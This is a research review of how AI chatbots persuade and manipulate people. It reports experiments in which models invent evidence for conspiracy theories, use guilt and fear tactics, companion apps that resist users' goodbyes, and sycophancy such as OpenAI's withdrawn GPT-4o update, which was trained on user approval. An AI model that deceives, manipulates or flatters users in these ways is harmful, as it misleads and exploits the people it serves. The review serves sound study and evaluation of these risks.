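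An intent disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. A campaign could instruct its chatbot to win votes for a housing plan but tell users that it "answers questions about housing", which would be accurate but misleading. Campaigns with the most to hide have the strongest reason to write such a notice, and those that disclose their intent honestly lose goodwill. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They suggest the EU's law on political advertising as a model, even though it doesn't cover chatbots, because it requires advertisers to name the sponsor and explain any targeting.

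Smith and colleagues' tool has a similar weakness. Its tags came from a plan in which the chatbot recorded the tactic it was about to use, and no real manipulator would share such a plan. The researchers also tried to detect tactics from the text alone, but their classifier agreed with human coders only slightly more often than chance. AI Watchdog works without the chatbot's cooperation, but it raises false alarms and has to read every conversation. Its designers point out that such a monitor could itself steer people if its owner had the wrong incentives.

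A school, a regulator or a browser maker could issue Orchinik and Rand's general warning without the cooperation of the campaign or company behind a chatbot. But users would still have to work out which chatbots to distrust.

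## Chatbots told to argue for conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues tested how people respond when a chatbot is allowed to invent evidence. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI model that the researchers had told to argue either for it or against it. Most of the models were about as good at increasing people's belief in a theory as at reducing it. In the first two experiments, people also rated the chatbots that argued for the theory more highly than those that argued against it.

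### Belief in both directions

Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, such as that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. A fact-checking model with web access rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate.

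The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had lost its safeguards through extra training, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. The fourth used newer models from four companies and again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief and how many claims supporting a theory the fact-checking model rated false.

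| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The fourth experiment also included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which mostly did not follow the instruction to promote conspiracy theories. The researchers had no control group that talked about something else, because earlier studies with this method had found almost no change in such groups.

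### What "no consistent truth advantage" means

A chatbot has a truth advantage if it is more persuasive when the evidence supports its side. In the first experiment, promoting a theory moved people 1.5 points further than debunking it, though the data are also consistent with debunking moving them further by about one point at most. In the second, debunking moved people about one point further, and the difference could plausibly have been as large as 3.6 points. Claude was more persuasive when promoting theories, and Gemini when debunking them. The chatbots may therefore have had a small truth advantage in some cases, but not a reliable one.

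This result applies to people who hadn't made up their minds, because those are the people Costello and colleagues recruited. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from their quiz experiments in which an AI argued against a participant's answer. The AI succeeded more often when it argued for the truth, by an estimated 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. The difference was larger in the confident group mainly because people who were confidently right held on to their answers. Whether the AI is arguing for the truth should therefore make the least difference with undecided people, and someone who is sure that the moon landings happened may be much harder to mislead.

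In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Promotion made up for this in the average with smaller shifts among more people, many of whom ended up thinking the theory might have something in it. Part of the gap may come from the scale. The average starting belief was 55, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

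### Truth and lies in a paid quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested deception in an earlier experiment, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Some took it alone, while others chatted about each question with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, or with a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. For each question, the software told the persuader to argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and "may or may not be helpful".

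People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, with scores of 78.0% and 62.4%.

Claude's lies therefore lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, while its honest arguments raised it by 12.2. But people working alone were already right most of the time, so there were fewer wrong answers to correct than right answers to undo. Honest arguments had the larger effect proportionally, removing about 41% of the wrong answers, while lies removed about 22% of the right ones.

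Some quiz takers learned to be wary of Claude. Those who remained at least 80% confident in the right answer after Claude had argued for the wrong one probably thought it was mistaken or dishonest. People went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before such an experience and 60.5% afterwards. People who had the same experience with a human persuader went along just as often as before. Jones and colleagues saw no such learning unless they told participants the right answers. They asked harder questions and didn't pay participants for accuracy, which may explain the difference.

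### Better reviews for the chatbot that misled

Costello and colleagues asked participants to rate the chatbot after the conversation. In the first experiment, people whose chatbot had promoted a theory gave it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.14 for the debunking chatbot. They also rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5) and found it more collaborative (0.83 compared with 0.41 on a scale from −2 to 2). The second experiment produced the same pattern. One sentence in the paper reports the reverse for all four experiments combined, but this is probably an error, because it conflicts with the abstract and these detailed results.

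Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whose chatbot had promoted a theory and by 0.37 among those whose chatbot had debunked one. The difference is very small (0.09 SD), and a difference of the same size in the second experiment narrowly missed statistical significance. It is fair to report that being misled didn't damage trust, but saying that lying makes people trust AI more would exaggerate the result.

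The survey didn't ask whether the chatbot had lied, so these ratings are only indirect evidence of whether participants noticed false claims. Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally biased, which is reasonable because both argued for one side. But 22.8% of standard GPT-4o's claims were false when it promoted theories, compared with 4.5% when it debunked them, and participants still thought the promoting chatbot had better arguments. If many of them had noticed the false claims, its ratings should have been lower.

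Costello and colleagues suggest that agreement may explain some of the participants' warmth toward the chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories. Participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so this chatbot affirmed their judgment while the debunking one had to challenge it. The format probably strengthened the effect, because each conversation opened with the participant's own description of the theory. A chatbot that replies "you may be on to something" will seem more collaborative than one that disagrees, even if its facts are wrong.

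Agreement explains the ratings for new information less well. People have usually heard the official account of a famous event, while a chatbot that can make up documents and witnesses can always offer something new. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing participants who started below 50 with those who started above it. If people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, those who leaned against their theory should prefer the debunking one.

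People who already trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, perhaps because they had seen it make mistakes. Political views made no reliable difference.

### Asking people whether the chatbot lied

At the end of Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 123 students rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that any wrong statements were honest mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had told the advisor to argue for a wrong answer. The students had learned the right answer after every conversation, so those whose advisor had always been wrong knew it was unreliable. They rated honest mistakes 5.7 and deliberate instruction 5.9, compared with 4.3 and 4.2 among students whose advisor had always been right. Students with the unreliable advisor therefore found both explanations more likely, and rated the two about equally.

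Suspicion gave people limited protection, even when it was well founded. The students rated the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet it persuaded them on 61% of the final questions, the ones they had felt least sure about. In a later experiment, people who never learned the right answers rated an always-wrong chatbot as more deceptive than an always-right one, but it persuaded them about as often.

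In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) studied the question through a detective game at an Italian science festival. Visitors questioned two chatbots about a fictional crime, knowing that one was allowed to deceive them, and then chose which to shut down. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and answered up to four questions. Because players had to choose one of the two, being suspicious of both couldn't improve their score, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

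Players found the deceiver in 56.6% of 415 games. Those who asked all eight questions did no better (56.4%), and those who directly accused a chatbot did worse than those who didn't (50.6% compared with 60.2%), perhaps because the chatbot could respond with a convincing denial. The deceiver gave shorter answers, used words like "perhaps" more often, and asked players about three times as many questions. A simple statistical rule based on these habits identified the deceiver 75.6% of the time.

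That comparison is a little unfair to the players, because the researchers fitted the rule using other games whose answers they knew, while a first-time player had no examples to learn from. Looking for hesitant answers also may not work elsewhere. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude used fewer hedging words and more absolute ones, such as "completely", than the human persuaders did.

### What limited the damage

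Correcting participants afterwards worked well. Costello and colleagues told everyone whose chatbot had promoted a theory that it might have used false information, and a second chatbot then rebutted the first one's false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. However, the correction came within minutes, and the second chatbot had the full transcript and the first one's instructions. Someone misled outside an experiment is unlikely to get such a thorough correction.

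Being misled also did little to make people more willing to spread the theories. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in support of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude and Grok promoted theories, the share who would post in support rose by only 8.8 and 8.5 points, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. Gemini had no detectable effect.

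In the paper, debunking had 28 times as much effect on posts as promotion did across all conversations, but only about three times as much in those where the model followed its instructions. The first figure is high largely because GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote theories. People who come to believe a dubious theory may not share it because doing so could embarrass them. Their silence protects their friends from the theory, but it may also mean that nobody finds out what they believe and corrects them.

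Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the effect of promotion by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the model didn't do so, and it often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The paper's discussion credits the improvement largely to these conversations, but a rough calculation suggests that they explain about 3 points of the 7-point drop in promotion's effect, and that weaker persuasion in the other conversations explains the remaining 4.

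The accuracy instruction couldn't remove the effect entirely, because true facts can support a false conclusion. Belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, where a fact-checker might find few errors.

GPT-5.2 had no accuracy instruction, but when told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined in another 15.6%. People's belief in their theory fell 14 points after they talked to it. The abstract describes the model as having "almost entirely refused", although it promoted the theory in 21.4% of conversations.

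### Chatbots that nobody has told to lie

Ordinary chatbots aren't usually instructed to argue for conspiracy theories. The experiments show what could happen if a company, or anyone else who builds a chatbot on a company's model, decided to mislead its users. This would not have taken much skill, since standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which introduced the test of obedience that Costello and colleagues used, had already found that many leading models would argue for conspiracy theories when simply asked to, despite company policies against it.

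Refusal may also depend on how harmful the lie sounds. In 702 conversations in Jones and colleagues' study, GPT-5, a predecessor of GPT-5.2, never abandoned its assigned answer, although many of the assigned answers were wrong. A wrong quiz answer sounds fairly harmless, and Jones and colleagues explained in the instructions that participants had agreed to be deceived.

FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Just Asking Questions*, tested ordinary chatbots without telling them to lie. In November 2024, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok and other chatbots about nine conspiracy theories, posing as someone "casually curious". Some questions were neutral and others assumed the theory was true, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?". Safeguards varied widely between products and theories, and were strongest on racist theories and on national traumas such as 9/11. Companies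 have since replaced those models, so the audit is mainly evidence that a chatbot with safeguards on one subject may lack them on another.

The size of the belief changes shouldn't be assumed to apply to everyday use. An ordinary chatbot's unintentional errors don't all support one conclusion, and few users spend several minutes discussing a theory they are unsure about. People's difficulty in spotting falsehoods is more likely to apply, because an invented document looks the same whether the chatbot produced it on instruction or by mistake.

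The results are also a poor guide to a model that a developer has trained to favour a falsehood. Jones and colleagues point out that the true answer in their experiments was also the AI's usual answer. Any advantage for the truth might come from the model arguing better for what it would have said anyway. In that case, a developer who changed the model's usual answer to the false one would remove the advantage.

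## Tests of guilt, fear and other manipulative tactics

A chatbot can also steer people without inventing evidence, for example by making them feel guilty or afraid. In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues tested such tactics in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They counted how often the company's Gemini 3 Pro model used manipulative tactics and, separately, how often people changed their minds or acted on what they had heard. When the model used the tactics far more often, it did not reliably change more people's minds or actions.

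### One-sided chatbots and one-sided cards

Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some Americans considered whether Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, should require recipients to work, study or volunteer. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a sum in pounds or rupees) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between a strong supplement with more risks and a gentler one. Everyone recorded their view on a 100-point scale, learned more about the subject, and then recorded it again.

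The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three ways of learning more. Two groups talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges. For one group, the researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and told it to use manipulative tactics. For the other, they gave it the covert goal without the tactics and told it not to deceive people or make things up. The third group used no AI and turned over flip cards with short arguments that also favoured one side. Because all three groups were exposed to persuasion, the results measure the chatbot's effect relative to one-sided flip cards, not its total effect.

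Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus to donate, invest or try the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned at the end.

### Counting the tactics

The researchers looked for eight "manipulative cues":

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- turning the user against another group
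- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- making users doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second AI model, the judge, read every reply in the public policy experiments and marked any cues. The researchers had checked the judge only on policy conversations, so they didn't count cues in finance or health.

The judge found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Each conversation contained at least five replies. If cues were spread randomly across replies, about 84% of five-reply conversations in the first group and about 37% in the second would contain at least one. Many people in the second group therefore probably saw a manipulative cue too.

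The judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time on a harder set full of borderline cases. The human raters may be part of the problem, because in a small sample of the hard cases, experts agreed with them no more than chance would predict, and with the judge only slightly more. Readers differ, for example, on whether a warning that a policy will cause deaths is scaremongering or a fair point.

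False alarms on clearly neutral replies seem rare. When the researchers had the model simply help simulated users reach a decision, the judge found cues in 1.9% of replies.

### How many people changed

The table gives the share of people who changed their view in the direction the chatbot or cards favoured. "Switched" covers people who started on the opposite side and crossed the midpoint of the scale. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

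| Outcome | Chatbot with instructions to manipulate | Chatbot with only a covert goal | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance: switched | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health: switched | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |

In public policy, both chatbots had a larger effect than the cards, and the two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure. They may still have differed in effectiveness. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that the instructions to manipulate could have changed the share of people who switched by anything from a 3-percentage-point decrease to a 9-point increase. Still, the instructions made cues more than three times as common, while the effect on people grew little, if at all.

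Appeals to fear or guilt may backfire. People whose conversations contained them were less likely to move towards the model's position, whereas turning people against another group and casting doubt on those around them were both associated with more movement towards it. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting. Replies full of warnings may also have left less room for facts, which Hackenburg and colleagues found to be very persuasive.

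The chatbots' advantage over the cards was largest in finance, where 49% of people strengthened their view with the manipulating chatbot, compared with 17% with the cards. That share is about 2.9 times as high, but Akbulut and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.76, which can make the difference sound bigger than it is. There, the instructions to manipulate did make a significant difference to whether people strengthened their view, though not to whether they switched.

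Health is the subject where manipulative instructions most clearly seemed to make a difference. The chatbot with only a covert goal did no better than the cards, and strengthened fewer people's views. The chatbot told to manipulate switched 55% of the people who initially disagreed with it, compared with 41% for the covert-goal version. Nobody counted manipulative cues in these conversations, so it is unclear whether the tactics caused the difference. Participants rated the manipulative version as more knowledgeable (3.32 out of 5, compared with 2.78), so the covert-goal version may simply have been a weaker conversational partner. The chatbots were also compared with unusually persuasive cards, which were written as reviews from people who had tried the supplements and changed more minds than the cards in the other two subjects.

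People's actions changed less than their opinions. About 40% of people in each chatbot group signed a matching petition, compared with 34% in the cards group. In finance, 62% and 60% of the chatbot groups staked some of their bonus, compared with 52% of the cards group. In health, about 10% of each group gave up money for a supplement, with no significant differences between groups.

### India compared with the UK and the US

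Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed significantly from each other in 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to take action, including action that cost them money.

These comparisons combine the chatbot groups with the flip-card group, so they don't show that Indians are easier to manipulate. People in India may have been readier to sign or donate whatever they had read. Indian participants also considered different policies and funds, and their bonuses were in rupees. The results still show that a company can't test a chatbot on Americans and assume that the figures hold in India.

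### What participants thought of the chatbot

After the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed that the chatbot had given a "balanced and objective perspective". In public policy, the average rating was 3.70 out of 5 when the model had only a covert goal and 3.50 when it also had instructions to manipulate. Both averages are above the midpoint, though each chatbot had argued for one side throughout. The difference is small (about 0.16 SD), but with more than a thousand people in each group, it is unlikely to be due to chance. Helpfulness ratings were almost identical, at 4.25 and 4.24.

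In finance, the manipulating version scored slightly lower for balance (3.47 compared with 3.56) and slightly higher for helpfulness (4.06 compared with 3.90). In health, participants rated both versions poorly for balance (2.64 and 2.48). So participants could be critical, but their ratings barely depended on whether the chatbot was manipulating them. The survey had no question about whether the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, and someone can find a chatbot one-sided without suspecting it of using guilt trips.

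### What a manipulation score leaves out

A company could easily publish a count of cues as a "manipulation score" for each new model, but the score might not reflect how persuasive the model is. In DeepMind's policy experiments, versions that would have scored 30.3% and 8.8% influenced similar numbers of people. A developer could also improve the score by removing appeals to guilt and fear without making the model less persuasive. None of the eight cues covers lukewarm descriptions of the alternatives, which strongly predicted success in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment.

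The score also depends on the test conversations. With simulated users, the model used cues in 64.5% of replies when instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when given only a covert goal, more than double the rates with real participants. Akbulut and colleagues think simulated users converse differently. They were also able to instruct the model more aggressively because no real person would read its replies.

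Counting attempts at manipulation is still worthwhile. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it tries to bypass their reasoning. They call this "process harm" and distinguish it from the "outcome harm" of a bad decision. A score based on outputs can measure attempts, but readers are likely to take it as a measure of danger.

Many published benchmarks use no human subjects. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts written to provoke manipulative "dark patterns". Three AI judges found these patterns in 48% of replies on average, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is of historical interest only.

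The prompts were designed to bring out bad behaviour, so even at the time, the 48% figure didn't measure how often chatbots manipulated users in ordinary conversations. One of the six categories was willingness to produce harmful material, such as a story that someone could use as misinformation. That can be dangerous without manipulating the person who asked for it. The highest rate (79%) was for "sneaking", which means changing a text's meaning when summarising or rephrasing it, though some of those changes may have been errors.

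*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that detected tactics don't predict influence. In the study, 1,035 people in the UK and US asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Its instructions sometimes included a hidden aim. The researchers then applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation to the transcripts, and the results had almost no relationship with how far people's beliefs moved. The strongest correlation was 0.137, according to *Measuring Models' Manipulation*, a summary of the research.

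Most people's beliefs hardly moved (the median shift was 3.3 points out of 100), which makes any relationship harder to find. But AI models that estimated the change directly from the transcripts did better, with correlations of about 0.36 to 0.44, though they were also given each person's starting belief. Shen and colleagues counted movement in either direction, so someone whose belief moved the opposite way after a guilt trip still counted as changed. The detectors therefore predicted neither persuasion nor backlash.

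### Pleasant manipulation and crude manipulation

A smaller experiment also found that giving a chatbot a hidden aim mattered more than giving it a list of tactics. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about purchases or personal conflicts. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that didn't exist or blaming oneself for a personal conflict. Participants discussed their options with a neutral chatbot, one with a hidden aim, or one with both a hidden aim and a set of established psychological strategies.

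In the financial dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the chatbot that had a hidden aim, 59.6% with the one that also had the added strategies, and 28.3% with the neutral one. In the personal dilemmas, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The paper's abstract gives different financial figures for the hidden-aim chatbot (62.3%) and the neutral one (35.8%), which would narrow the gap between them from 33 percentage points to about 27. The added strategies had no detectable effect with either set of figures.

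However, the strategies may have made people more suspicious. In the financial decisions, 28.9% of people whose chatbot used the strategies mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose chatbot had only the hidden aim and none of those with the neutral chatbot. Each group had about 39 people, so these percentages represent roughly eleven people and five, and the difference between them could be due to chance. In the personal dilemmas, fewer than 10% of people in any group mentioned a hidden motive. More would probably have done so if the survey had asked.

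Most participants (76% to 87%, depending on the group) still found the manipulative chatbots helpful. The chatbot with strategies rarely used guilt, which appeared in 5.1% of its replies about personal dilemmas and 2.4% of those about money. More often, it tried to make people feel good. By contrast, when Smith and colleagues were developing their warning tool, their chatbot manipulated so openly in early interviews with 12 people that participants often recognised its intent without help. The researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

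People notice manipulation far more often when they can compare a manipulative reply with a neutral one. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each read 11 pairs of replies and said whether anything in them felt manipulative or deceptive. In one pair, a user asks which colour of light helps with sleep, and one reply adds priced night lights from particular brands. Thirty-one participants (91%) recognised the promotion. In the bookshop study, where readers saw only one chatbot and had asked for recommendations, 22.3% noticed a bias.

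Recognition was much lower for tactics that resemble good service. Only 56% objected to a padded answer that prolonged the conversation, and 50% to excessive flattery. Some people saw length as a sign of thoroughness. Others had the answer they wanted and paid little attention to the rest, or assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. People who rated their understanding of AI more highly were not consistently better at recognising the tactics.

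The overall recognition rate is unclear. Shi and colleagues report that participants recognised 310 of 374 manipulative replies (82.9%), but also that they recognised an average of about 7.5 out of 11 (68%). The higher figure may include people who agreed that a reply was manipulative only after the interviewer had explained the tactic. Neither figure measures how many people would also have called the neutral reply manipulative.

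In 57 of the 310 cases (18.4%), participants recognised the manipulation but still preferred the manipulative reply because it was convenient, comforting or fun. They also disagreed about whom to blame. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 people held the company responsible and 8 blamed the model, but when one gave dubious academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company.

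### Companion apps that don't want to say goodbye

Guilt is more common in companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character and earn more when people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. In each of 200 conversations per app, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a goodbye message, and classified the reply.

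Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average of the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The abstract describes the messages as "1,200 real farewells", although no real users wrote them.

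Real users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three other datasets. If people on the five apps behave similarly, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would contain a manipulative reply to a goodbye. The audit can't show that the companies planned these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and the characters' creators may have made some of them possessive on purpose.

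To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 Americans chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion's reply was either neutral or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. In a separate survey, 1,137 people each read one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The neutral reply in the survey differed slightly from the one in the chats.

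| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Average time people stayed | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 70 |

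All five messages kept people longer than the neutral one. The abstract's claim that such messages raise engagement "by up to 14×" seems to refer to the number of messages people sent, which rose from 0.23 to 3.60 on average with the "one more thing" reply. The time they stayed rose about sixfold, to a little over a minute and a half. Participants said goodbye when instructed to, so they may have been less determined to leave than people who needed to go.

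People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after all five replies. Guilt explained none of the effect, even when the companion begged, although it may matter more in a relationship that has lasted months. Among a sample of people who wrote back, 75.4% repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. Repeated goodbyes add to an app's usage figures just as messages from people enjoying themselves do.

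In the survey, people rated all five messages as more manipulative than the neutral one. But the "one more thing" reply, which kept people chatting longest, made them no more likely to want to leave the app, criticise it to others or see it sued. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulative messages would probably remove the ones that beg users to stay but miss this one.

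## Chatbots that flatter and agree

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users who tried the update in OpenAI's tests had seemed to like it.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. A complaint on its user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, says the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, user feedback and other early signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

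Training on user approval probably contributed to the problem. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. If people tend to click thumbs-up when a chatbot praises their weak business plan and thumbs-down when it points out missing costs, the model will learn to praise weak plans. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

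None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Results from a trial with a small number of users looked positive. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". In its first post on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

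The good trial results and the later complaints are compatible. An average rating can rise while a minority of users are appalled, and users who enjoy praise once may become suspicious when every idea gets it. Neither post gives the share of users who noticed the change. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if just one in a thousand had complained, that would have been half a million people.

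### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how approval from AI affects people's view of a personal conflict. They added a third experiment to the two in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, for a total of 2,405 American participants.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. One version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The table shows how many points higher or lower people's ratings were with the approving version than with the other, on scales from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust).

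| Rating | Approving chatbot compared with disapproving one |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 |

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They read one reply, then wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 75% of those who read a disapproving one. Telling people that the reply came from a human instead of an AI made them trust it more, but had no detectable effect on its influence.

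Participants rated the flattering chatbot as better and more trustworthy, but not clearly as more objective. In their written comments on the live chat, they used words like "objective" and "fair" about equally often for both versions. The difference in perceived objectivity was starker in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that participants viewed chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased.

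Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap in the table may therefore exist because the disapproving chatbot made people doubt themselves. Its lower ratings are also weak evidence that people dislike candour, since a good adviser wouldn't condemn everyone who asked for help. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who felt vindicated may have been right.

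### Agreement with a beginner's mistakes

Harm is easier to measure when a task has right answers. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to fix two small machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes, using a different one for each program. One was instructed to validate the students' ideas, while the other tended to correct mistaken ones.

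Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement in the program's score with the correcting chatbot. With the agreeing one they achieved 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from none. Yet they rated the two about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, but they thought the correcting chatbot had offered more alternative ideas and that their program had improved more with it.

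When interviewers asked about differences between the chatbots, 12 of the 24 students said they had noticed none. Another five mentioned something unrelated to sycophancy, such as formatting, and seven described one chatbot as more agreeable or less willing to suggest alternatives. Bo and colleagues report that many students had noticed different answers but attributed them to their own prompts, though they don't say how many. Both students they cite as examples were among the 12 who said they had noticed no difference. One blamed uninformed questions, and the other blamed a failure to ask open-ended ones. The 12 therefore probably include some people who noticed a difference and blamed themselves. Their mistake was reasonable because the two programs had different errors and called for different questions.

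The study is small, but it can support the finding on performance, at least for beginners doing this kind of task, because the gap was large and every student used both chatbots. It can't show what share of the public would recognise sycophancy. Seven of the 24 students did, so the share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 51%. The similar ratings are weak evidence that students liked the chatbots equally, because the researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations and could easily have missed a smaller one.

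### Why flattery is hard to recognise

Many of the traits that make a chatbot sycophantic also make it pleasant to use. A sycophantic chatbot takes the user's ideas seriously and encourages them, as a polite one does, but it does so even when the ideas are bad. This may be why only half of the people Shi and colleagues interviewed objected to excessive flattery.

The chatbot is also endorsing an opinion that the user gave it. A user may notice an invented date because it conflicts with something they know, but someone who already believes a colleague was rude won't be surprised when the chatbot agrees.

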